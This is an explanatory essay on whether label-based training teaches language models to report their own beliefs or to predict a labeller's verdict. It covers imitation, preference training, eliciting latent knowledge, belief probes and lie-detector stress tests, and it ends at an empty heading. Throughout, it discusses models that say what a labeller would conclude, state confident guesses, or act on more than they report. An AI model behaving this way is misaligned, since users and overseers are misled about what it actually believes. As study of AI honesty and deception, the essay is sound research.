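# Should AI models be trained to predict human conclusions or to report their own beliefs?

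## How labels teach a model to answer questions

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers teach it to answer questions largely with labels, which are answers, verdicts or preferences that a labeller supplies during training. The labeller may be a person, a person with tools, or another model. A model can learn from the same labels either to say what the labeller would conclude or to say what it concludes itself. These answers are often the same, but problems arise when they differ.

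Suppose a model has read a short program that calculates how many nights a hotel guest stayed, and a user asks whether the program contains a fault. The program calls a routine that turns each date into a number, then subtracts arrival from departure. The model has not seen the routine's code. If the routine returns the day of the year, the program miscounts the nights for anyone who stays over New Year. If it counts days from a fixed date in the past, the program works correctly. The model assigns an 80% probability to a fault, based on how the rest of the code uses the routine.

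Three people could label this program. A skimmer sees a tidy subtraction and answers that there is no fault. A peer has the same knowledge as the model, has analysed the program just as thoroughly, and also arrives at 80%. A tester runs the program on a stay from 30 December to 2 January, gets minus 362 nights, and knows that there is a fault.

### Before the labels

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text. They adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The Allen Institute for AI has made the whole training process for the Olmo 3 models public, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

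*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) points out that most of what people write is evidence that somebody made a claim, but leaves open whether the claim is true. A pretrained model therefore learns a lot about both faults in code and what people tend to say about code. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for lay readers, gives an everyday example. A model asked what happens if you break a mirror may answer seven years of bad luck, because text that begins that way often ends that way. If it is then asked whether that is true, it may well answer that it's a superstition, which is also a good prediction of text.

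Labels come in after pretraining, during a stage called post-training, which is usually shorter. For the larger Olmo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining and the stages attached to it took roughly 47 days, and post-training about 9. Anthropic likewise says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. Developers can use labels in post-training in three main ways, and Olmo 3 went through a version of each.

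### Imitation

The most direct way is to write down a good answer and train the model to reproduce it. This is imitation; engineers usually call it supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes behaviour cloning. Mechanically it hardly differs from pretraining. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the developer collects pairs of prompts and responses and applies the same next-token objective to them. For a whole answer, the quantity that training pushes down is

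loss = −log(probability the model gives to the labeller's answer).

Suppose the skimmer has labelled the hotel program "no fault", and the model initially gives that answer a probability of 20%. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.11. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the labeller's answer, not on whether the hotel's program works. If the tester had written the label, training with the same formula would have made the model more likely to answer "fault".

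The best-known early use of this method on a general assistant is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, whose written demonstrations went into a set of about 13,000 training prompts. The instructions asked the contractors to attend to truthfulness, but a contractor who believes something false will write it down in good faith, and the model will learn to write it too.

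### Preferences and the reward model

Labellers can also compare answers that a model has produced. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the lot. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. They fitted it so that the gap between two numbers gives the odds of a labeller preferring one answer to the other:

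probability that the labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. If answer A scores two points higher, the formula gives an 88% chance that the labeller picks A.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model (a separate network) scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments. Training therefore rewards answers that the reward model estimates a labeller would probably prefer.

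That estimate was rough. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted preferences with 72% accuracy for people whose labels were in the training data and 70% for people whose labels were not. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

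In the hotel program example, the skimmer sees two answers side by side, one saying that the code is fine and one saying that it fails over New Year. He may prefer the first because it matches his impression, or the second may lead him to read the code more carefully. Comparing answers can teach the labeller something that writing one from scratch would not, but a confident wrong answer can also mislead him.

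Preference training can make a model more accurate when labellers can check its answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers can catch these inventions by comparing the answer with the text. They can't do this in the hotel case, because nobody has opened the file that contains the decisive routine.

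Developers have since simplified this process. One common method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. An AI model can also replace the human labeller. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from a process in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the answers. With either change, training still rewards the answer that the judge prefers, but an AI judge may have different knowledge from a human contractor and make different mistakes.

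### Scoring against a known result

When a computer can check the answer to a question, a developer can replace the reward model with a fixed rule that gives one point if the model's answer matches the known result and zero if it does not. This is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls it the de facto method in fields such as mathematics and code. For code, the checker may be a suite of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output.

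If the model is graded against the tester's result, it gets a point for answering "fault" and none for "no fault", whatever the skimmer thinks. This rewards the model for being right, provided the check is correct. A test suite that never tries a stay over New Year will pass the hotel program, and the "known result" will then be as wrong as the skimmer was.

A one-or-nothing reward also encourages guessing, a weakness that *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) highlights. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a fault, its expected reward for answering "fault" is 0.8 points. At 55%, the expected reward is 0.55 points, while admitting that it isn't sure would earn nothing. In both cases the model does best to answer "fault" without qualification, so the user can't tell how confident it is.

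The remedy in that work is to have the model state a confidence along with its answer, and to score both. A proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating its real probability, scores the confidence. The model in the example therefore does best to say 80% if that is its real probability.

### Two policies with the same record

When the model's view and the labeller's view differ, which of the two does training push the model to give?

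Watching a model during training does not always show whether it has learned to report its own view, which is roughly what people mean by an honest answer, or to predict what the skimmer would say. Suppose the model is trained on a thousand programs, some with glaring faults and some with none, and the skimmer labels all of them correctly. If the model also works out the right answer for every program, both policies give the same answers.

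| Program | Skimmer's label | Answer if the model reports its own view | Answer if the model predicts the skimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Sound program | No fault | No fault | No fault |
| Hotel program | No fault | Probably a fault (80%) | No fault |

The two policies give the same answers on the thousand easy programs, so they get the same score whether the developer uses imitation, preferences or a check against the known result. Their answers differ only on something like the hotel program.

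In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model that answers questions about what a security camera shows. It could report its own picture of events, or it could be what they call a "human simulator" and work out what a human would believe. If the people who label the training data never make a mistake, both kinds of model give the same answers on that data and so get the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce.

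*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the hotel program. An engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. The model may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict the engineer's label. Both strategies are optimal in training, but they give different answers when code has failures too subtle for the engineer to detect.

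Correct labels are thus compatible with either policy. But once the training set includes the hotel program, predicting the skimmer fits the data better than the other policy if the skimmer labeled the program, and worse if the tester did. Which policy fits better therefore depends largely on who labels the hard cases and whether the training data includes any.

### Questions that people cannot check

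The choice between the two policies matters in practice because much of the appeal of a capable model is in answering questions that users have no good way to settle. It would matter little if users only asked about programs they could test, since they could run the program and check the answer.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might have more knowledge than its user. The model may have access to something the user lacks, just as the astronomer Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846 when others had only inferred the planet from the orbit of Uranus. Or both may have the same data, but only the model can interpret it. In their example, a drone sends its operator raw laser scanner output. She sees all the points on her screen but can't interpret them, while the drone's software can use them to infer the shape and distance of nearby objects.

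The 2021 essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives a more everyday example. An AI system trades shares for its owner and buys a stock because it predicts a merger. The owner wants to know about the predicted merger and the talks between executives from which the system inferred it. An answer that only repeats what the owner would have guessed is useless to him.

Developers can't train on such questions directly, because nobody can supply reliable labels for them. They train on questions people can answer and rely on the model to apply the right policy to the rest. When the essay appeared, researchers disagreed about whether it would. According to the essay, a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly, while many AI alignment researchers doubted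 the whole project.

Checking which policy a model has learned is itself difficult. To measure InstructGPT's honesty, Ouyang and colleagues would have had to compare the model's answer with its "belief" about the right answer. They saw no way to identify a belief in a network they could not interpret, so they instead measured truthfulness, or whether the answers matched the facts.

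## What it means for a model to report its own belief

The InstructGPT researchers wanted to compare their model's answers with its beliefs. That requires separating the belief from other things an answer might match, of which there are four in the hotel example.

| What the answer could match | In the hotel example |
|---|---|
| The truth | The program has a fault |
| The model's belief | 80% likely that there is a fault |
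| The labeller's conclusion | The skimmer answers "no fault" |
| The model's prediction of that conclusion | 95% likely that the skimmer will answer "no fault" |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If someone shows the model the missing routine, its belief in a fault rises to nearly 100%, but it still predicts that the skimmer will see nothing wrong. If the skimmer missed the same bug last year, he may answer "fault" this time, and a model without that information will predict his answer wrongly.

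The prediction in the last row is also a belief, but it is about the skimmer. A model that tells a manager "your reviewer will probably pass this program" reports this belief honestly, and the manager may find it useful. The model misleads only when somebody asks whether the program works and it answers "no fault" because the skimmer would. A model that had examined the code and found it sound would give the same answer, so the user can't tell whether the model has judged the program or predicted the skimmer's verdict.

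### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show causes and effects among chance events, an AI system's decisions and the score it receives. Their main example is a weather reporter, a system that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about rainfall against the measurements. But if someone asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded, the developers have nothing to score the answer against, though the system can make an informed guess because sunshine affects the other readings.

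The definitions need two diagrams, one of how the weather actually works and one of how the system takes it to work. Write Y for the thing the question is about and y for the answer. Then

the answer y is truthful if Y = y;

the answer y is honest if P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where P is the probability according to the system's own diagram. An honest answer is therefore the system's best guess, given what it has observed.

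Suppose the readings lead the system to assign 60% to sunshine, 20% to rain and 20% to fog. The honest answer is that the sun was shining. If there was in fact fog, that answer is still honest but untruthful, while "fog" would be truthful but dishonest. These definitions assume that the system and its developers use the same concepts to describe the world. If the system had no concept that corresponded to sunshine, it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer, a problem that Friedl and colleagues leave aside.

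Only the ranking of the possible answers matters here. The model in the hotel example can honestly answer "fault" whether it assigns that answer 80% or 51%. With more than two options, a reporter can even count as honest when it gives an answer it thinks is probably wrong. For example, a weather reporter that assigns 40% to sunshine, 35% to fog and 25% to rain counts as honest when it answers "sunshine".

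Friedl and colleagues accept that one could read the question as asking for a probability, which would require a different definition of honesty. They read it as asking for the model's best guess, partly because language models mostly make plain assertions in conversation. Reporting a probability is a stricter standard, since the probability the model states has to match the one it assigns. It is also more useful to the hotel's owner, who might pay for a test at 51% and go straight to a repair at 99%.

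### When honest answers are also true

Developers can't look up a system's probabilities and reward it for reporting them. They could reward true answers instead and hope to get honest ones, but an answer can be true without being honest, and vice versa. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with two football referees.

A referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so when they wrongly report that a player is offside, he repeats their mistake. He is honest, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he thinks somebody has bribed them, so he disallows a goal that they correctly report was onside. He is honest too, but he had the information he needed to get the call right.

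Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that honest and truthful answers coincide when neither problem is present. The agent must be in a position to guess correctly, meaning that its observations leave only one possible answer, which rules out the trusting referee's problem. It must also be capable enough, which rules out the suspicious referee's problem.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that as an agent approaches the best possible performance under every change to its environment, its internal model of that environment approaches the real one. In the real environment, the agent's observations give the true answer a probability of 100%, so as the agent becomes more capable, the probability it assigns to the true answer must eventually rise above 50%. No other answer can then be more probable, so the agent's best guess is true. Above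 this level of capability, always answering honestly is the same as always answering truthfully.

The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet two further conditions. The best answer must depend on the state of the world, and the answer must not influence the things that determine its score. A share-price forecast that moves the price would break the second condition.

The hotel program doesn't meet the theorem's main requirement, because the code the model has seen doesn't settle the question. Even a perfect reasoner could give an honest answer that is wrong. The theorem is more relevant to cases like the drone, whose operator can't interpret the scanner data. If that data settles the question, greater capability can make honest answers true.

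Rewarding true answers can favour honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong. Suppose a flawless reviewer checks a referee's every call on video, and the referee earns a point for each correct one. If he trusts his linesmen, he does best by always following them, because their report is his best guess, even though he will occasionally lose a point. But if the reviewer makes mistakes that the referee can learn to anticipate, he will score better by making the call that the reviewer will accept.

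### Whether there is a belief to report

The definition of honesty assumes that the system has its own probabilities. Some researchers doubt that language models do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They think this confuses what developers trained a system to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still came to track the truth about some things. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text.

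Herrmann and Levinstein themselves question whether anyone could find such beliefs. An experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. A model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. A model's fluent language isn't much of a guide to its beliefs either, because, as *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out, these models produce human-like text even though their structure is very unlike a human's.

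Researchers do have one advantage with models, which is that they can inspect every number inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look there, with a probe. This is a small separate program that takes in some of the model's internal activity while it processes a statement, and puts out a verdict on whether the model treats the statement as true. They suggest four standards for deciding whether the probe has found something like a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

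- Accuracy: the verdicts should mostly be right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the verdicts should fit together. A model that believes that Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a statement should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same probe should work on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
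- Use: the model should rely on what the probe has found. If researchers alter the internal activity that represents "umbrellas keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about what to carry in the rain.

Accuracy alone has already misled people. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate at telling true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

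Developers can easily add negations, but it is harder to remove everything else that tends to accompany truth. Researchers can only train a probe on settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe might be detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement. That would be a predicted human conclusion, which researchers are trying to distinguish from the model's own belief. Coherence does little to distinguish the two, because Herrmann and Levinstein expect popular opinion to be roughly coherent as well.

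The evidence on whether models meet the standards is mixed but has become more favourable. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity, because other researchers had found that a model seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about the same cities. Mendozza and Søgaard have since tested all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). In large models they found strong accuracy, and altering the internal activity their probes identified reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied data worked consistently across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

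Moderate coherence is a weakness if the aim is honest probabilities, and good calibration would not make up for it. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that widely used confidence estimates can look well calibrated and still systematically violate the conditions for coherent belief.

### Comparing what a model says with what it does

The other way to look for beliefs is to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. This requires some assumption about how a sensible agent behaves because, as Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent. Two 2026 studies that Wilder co-wrote make that assumption as weak as possible.

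Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation about the same patient, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model states 30% for each of a hundred patients, then diagnoses the condition in twenty and rules it out in eighty. If the 30% sums up everything the model has worked out about these patients, the twenty should have the condition about as often as the eighty. If they have it more often, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. The researchers say that a rational agent that behaved this way would "know more than they say".

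The test covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and children brought in with fever or persistent crying, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the models' decisions carried extra information about who was ill.

Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the model's stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. On average, adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 5% for both DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at high effort. The reduction varied widely between tasks. On heart disease it was 10% for GPT-5 at high effort and 22% for DeepSeek R1, while on diabetes it was below 1% for every model except Llama.

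These gaps don't show that the models were hiding anything. If a model rounds the probabilities it reports, the reports lose some information that its decisions might still reflect. Preferences can also look like knowledge. If a model sincerely underestimates the effect of age but diagnoses older patients more readily for some other reason, it will appear to know more than it reports. Yamin and colleagues counted such cases as belief because nobody could tell the difference from outside.

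Passing the test would not prove much by itself either, since a model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly did not in only one. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass both tests.

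In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could account for most of what a model says and does about a case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. They asked the model 16 questions about each case: one for a numerical probability, two for a rougher judgment of how likely the event was, and 13 for decisions, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

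Researchers inferred one degree of belief per case from some of a model's answers, then used it to predict the answers they had held back. For highly capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder then made the same predictions from the stated numerical probability alone. For the best models, this achieved over 90% of the improvement over guessing that came from using all the other answers. For instance, if the full set of answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order more than 86% correctly. The 90% measures how well one answer predicts the model's others, not the share of answers that are honest or correct.

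For weaker models, the stated probability was a considerably worse guide, and their decisions also depended on the wording of the choice. These models often needed more confidence to act when Smolin and Wilder framed the choice as a bet than when they gave an explicit probability threshold. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

Together the two studies make it reasonable to think that a strong model has something stable to report on questions like these, and that asking for a probability elicits most of it. They can't establish that what it reports is its own view of the patient. A model could always work out what a typical doctor would think, state the doctor's probability and make the doctor's decisions. Its words and actions would closely agree, and one number would account for both, but that number would be a prediction of the doctor's conclusion.

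The same model can also reach different beliefs on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Around half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs on the hotel program might therefore end at 70% and 85%, and the model would be reporting honestly if it gave 70% in the first and 85% in the second.

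### A model that plays a role

Role-play is a harder case for the definition, because users and developers can ask a model to argue for claims it would otherwise reject. If a developer tells a model that it is a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, and a user asks whether the Earth orbits the Sun, the model will say no, in character. Is that answer dishonest?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, say that it is a lie. They judge it against the model's default belief, which they define as the position that its ordinary assistant character consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. To establish this, they asked each question five times with the instruction to be a helpful assistant. An answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie even if it suits the role. They grant that such answers are not clear examples of deception, but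 a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to it whatever the reason the model produced it.

One study collected 8,916 answers from three models, using 15 characters for the models to play, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. It tested whether eight existing probes could tell answers that agreed with a model's default belief from answers that contradicted it. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes at first ranked an agreeing answer above a contradicting one about 86% to 94% of the time. But all the false answers came with an instruction to play a character and none of the true ones did, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

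When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction, one probe's score fell from 90% to 33%, which is worse than guessing. Further tests suggested that many of the probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe, trained on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, scored 98% under the same character instruction. So the model's internal activity still distinguishes the assistant's answer from the character's while the model is playing the astronomer. This is some reason to think playing a role doesn't simply replace one set of beliefs with another.

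Calling every such answer a lie still seems too broad. As with the skimmer, the model has a belief about what the astronomer would say, and it can report that belief honestly. A user who asked for the character knows what kind of answer he is getting. But someone who can't see the developer's instruction will take the reply as a claim about the Earth and be misled.

The default belief is also a limited standard for honesty, because it comes from what the assistant says. This did little harm in the experiment, because Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant answered falsely and kept only basic facts, such as the shape of the Earth. The standard could fail badly on the hotel program. If training had taught the assistant to give the skimmer's verdict, it might answer "no fault" five times out of five, and that answer would then count as its default belief.

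## How the labeller's information decides which answer is rewarded

If a model states probabilities, we can calculate how far training on the skimmer's labels moves it from its own belief towards his verdict. The size of the shift depends on what the skimmer knows compared with what the model knows.

Let Y be 1 if a program has a fault and 0 if it doesn't. Let M be all the information the model has when it answers, and H all the information the labeller has when labelling. The label, L, can be a verdict (1 for "fault", 0 for "no fault") or a probability in between. The model's belief is P(Y | M), the probability of a fault given M. P(Y | H) is the probability of a fault given H.

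The model outputs a probability q, and the developer scores it by squared error, (L − q)², where lower is better. An output of 70% has an error of 0.09 if the label is "fault" and 0.49 if it is "no fault".

### The best report is the expected label

Many programs look alike to the model, in that they give it the same clues, but they don't all get the same label. Let m be the average label across these programs. In symbols, m = E[L | M], the expected label given what the model knows. The gap between the label and the model's report then splits into two parts:

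L − q = (L − m) + (m − q).

Squaring this and averaging over the programs gives

expected squared error = average of (L − m)² + (m − q)².

The squaring also produces a cross term, 2(L − m)(m − q), but this averages out to zero because labels fall above and below their own average by equal amounts. The model's answer doesn't affect the spread of the labels, (L − m)², so the model can only reduce (m − q)², which is zero when q = m and positive otherwise. It therefore does best by stating the expected label.

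The truth, Y, doesn't appear anywhere in this result. It affects the score only through the label.

Suppose a hundred programs resemble the hotel program, except that the surrounding code gives weaker clues. The model assigns each of them a 70% probability of a fault, and 70 of them do have one. The skimmer calls only five of the hundred faulty, so the expected label is 5%. If the model states 5%, its expected squared error is

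0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

If it honestly states 70%, the error is

0.05 × 0.3² + 0.95 × 0.7² = 0.470,

which is almost ten times as high. Now suppose the tester runs all hundred programs and labels 70 of them "fault". The honest 70% gives an error of 0.21, while 5% gives 0.6325. With the tester's labels, the model does best to state its belief.

The model's minimum possible error is much lower with the skimmer (0.0475) than with the tester (0.21), because the skimmer nearly always gives the same label. A developer who looked only at the training error might conclude that the skimmer's labels had produced the better model.

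### When the labeller knows everything the model knows

The model can do best by stating its belief even if the labeller doesn't know the truth. Suppose a reviewer sees everything the model sees and also reads some documentation for the missing routine. She then writes down the probability of a fault given all of this, P(Y | H). For half of the hundred programs the documentation raises the probability to 95%, and for the other half it lowers it to 45%. Her labels average 70%, which is what the model believed without the documentation.

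This is true whatever the documentation contains, as one can show in four steps:

1. Take the programs that look alike to the model, and sort them into groups according to what else the reviewer finds out about them.
2. Her label for each group is the share of programs in it that have a fault.
3. Her average label is the average of these shares, weighted by the size of each group.
4. That weighted average is the share of faulty programs in the whole collection, which is P(Y | M).

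In symbols,

E[P(Y | H) | M] = P(Y | M).

Mathematicians call this the law of total expectation. When it applies, predicting the labeller and reporting one's own belief give the same number.

The second step works only because the reviewer has all of the model's clues. If she lacked some, she would group these programs with others that the model can tell apart from them, and her label would be the share of faults in the larger group.

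### When the model knows everything the labeller knows

Suppose a manager knows that a fifth of the firm's programs have faults, and knows nothing about any particular program. He labels every program 20%. His labels are perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the programs he labels this way do have a fault. But if the model also knows the firm's record, it knows exactly what he will write. The average of a number one already knows is just that number, so

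E[P(Y | H) | M] = P(Y | H).

The model scores best by stating 20% for every program, even one in which it has found an obvious fault. For the hundred programs above, stating 20% gives an error of zero, and the honest 70% gives an error of 0.25. The two reports match only if the model's extra knowledge doesn't change the probability.

Calibrated labels are therefore not enough. The manager's labels would pass any test of calibration, yet a model trained on them would learn to ignore the code. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay about models that copy human demonstrations, describes a similar effect on behaviour. A model that knows more than the demonstrator may gather extra information, then discard it and decide as poorly as the human.

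Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for models that give a single best guess instead of a probability. If the labeller makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn how they arise, then every model that performs optimally in all conditions will give the labeller's answer instead of its own.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

The labeller and the model usually each have some information the other lacks. For example, an engineer might label programs using only an automated test, which catches half of all faults and never raises a false alarm. Of the hundred programs, 70 have faults and the test catches 35. She labels those 35 "fault" and the other 65 "no fault", so the model is rewarded most for stating a 35% chance of a fault.

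| Labeller | Best report | Error of the best report | Error of the honest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmer | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.470 |
| Engineer with the partial test | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.350 |
| Tester | 70% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The engineer's mistake is to treat a pass as proof that a program has no faults. But she could correct that mistake and still not reward the model's belief. Suppose she knows that a fifth of the firm's programs have faults. In a typical hundred, the test catches 10 of the 20 faulty programs and passes the other 90, including the 10 faulty ones it missed. She therefore assigns a 100% probability of a fault to a program that fails the test and 11% to one that passes. Her reasoning is sound, and her labels are calibrated across the firm. But on the model's hundred programs they average 42%, because she doesn't have the clues to faults that the model found in the code.

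If she also had the model's clues, she would start from 70%. Of the 65 programs that pass the test, 35 have faults, so she would label each of the 65 at 54%. Together with the 35 programs she labels 100%, her labels would average 70%. They would then reward the model for reporting its own belief, even though the test is the same.

### Yes-or-no labels

Even a labeller who knows everything the model knows and more, and who reasons perfectly, can lead the model to report something other than its belief by recording only a verdict.

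Suppose the model and a labeller both start with a 60% probability that a program has a fault. The labeller then investigates, and her probability rises to 80% a fifth of the time and falls to 55% the rest of the time. Her average is still 60%, so if she wrote down her probabilities, the model would score best by stating 60%. But if she writes down whichever verdict she thinks more likely, she writes "fault" every time, and the model scores best by stating 100%, even though four in ten of these programs have no fault.

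Rounding can also make a model less confident. If the labeller reached 90% for half of the programs and 30% for the other half, her average would again be 60%, but she would write "fault" for only half of them, and the model would do best to state 50%. The law of total expectation is about the average of her probabilities, and rounding each one to a verdict changes that average.

Developers can avoid this rounding by collecting the labeller's probabilities instead of her verdicts. In principle, she could also choose each verdict at random, writing "fault" 55% of the time when she is 55% sure. Each label would then be less informative, but the labels would have the right average. Developers can also wait until somebody has settled the question, because a probability of 0% or 100% doesn't need rounding.

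Preference labels have the same weakness. If every labeller thinks answer A is 55% likely to be the correct one, and chooses the answer they think is more likely to be correct, they will all choose A. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will assign a probability near 100% to a labeller preferring A, although each labeller is only 55% confident that A is correct.

Random labelling mistakes do less harm. Suppose the tester gets the right result every time but clicks the wrong button on a random tenth of the programs. Of the 70 faulty programs, 63 get the label "fault", along with three of the 30 sound ones, so the model earns the most reward by stating 66%. That is slightly below the correct 70%, but "fault" is still the more likely answer. Friedl and colleagues likewise note that training a model to give its best guess may still reward honesty when the developers' mistakes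 are unpredictable noise.

### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have studied a related question, which is when one person should adopt another's probability as her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Haim Gaifman introduced the term "expert probability" for a probability that someone tries to match in this way. In symbols, pr is an expert for a person whose own probabilities are P if

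P(A | pr(A) = x) = x

for every value x. If the weather forecaster gives rain a 10% chance, and that is all you need to hear to give it 10% yourself, then she is an expert for you about rain.

Here the model takes the place of the person, and the labeller that of the expert. The condition becomes P(Y | M, L = x) = x, so if the model learned the label, it would adopt it, even after taking account of everything else it knows. If this holds for every label, the model does best to report its own belief. This is because, among programs that look alike to the model, a share x of those labelled x have a fault, so the average label equals the share of all these programs that have a fault.

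The tester meets this condition without reading the code, because the model's clues don't matter once someone has settled the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a function that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood as presumably the ultimate expert. The skimmer fails the condition, because the model would still rate a fault as likely after he answers "no fault".

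Deference also fails when the person deferring has information that overrides the expert's. Someone who knows that a coin has landed heads shouldn't assign heads 50% just because the coin is fair. In training, however, the developer scores the model against the label whether or not the label deserves deference. If the labeller hasn't seen the coin land and writes 50%, a model that has seen it scores best by stating 50% too. *Evidence*, a philosophical work on how to respond to uncertainty about one's own evidence, states a version of the principle for bodies of evidence. This version applies only if the evidence one defers to is at least as informed as one's own, which is the requirement that H includes M.

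One possible standard is that the labeller only needs to be a better guide than the model. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you are deferring to an expert when you would prefer to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours. It is also equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. As *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) formulates it, if all you learn is that the expert's estimate is above some figure, your own estimate should then be above that figure too.

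The proposal is meant for "modest" experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions deserve deference. In one example, an expert is 70% confident of being in situation a when she is in a, and 40% confident of it when she is in b. Suppose a tester is modest in the same way. He runs a decisive test but never fully trusts the result, so he labels every faulty program 70% likely to be faulty and every sound one 40%. The model could use these labels to tell the two kinds apart perfectly. If it believes a program is 70% likely to be faulty, it would do at least as well in any decision about repairs by following the label as by relying on its own belief. But among 100 such programs, 70 labels of 70% and 30 labels of 40% average 61%, so the model scores best by answering 61%. Training on a labeller's judgments can therefore move the model's answer away from its belief even when the labeller deserves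 this kind of deference.

#### Correcting for the labeller

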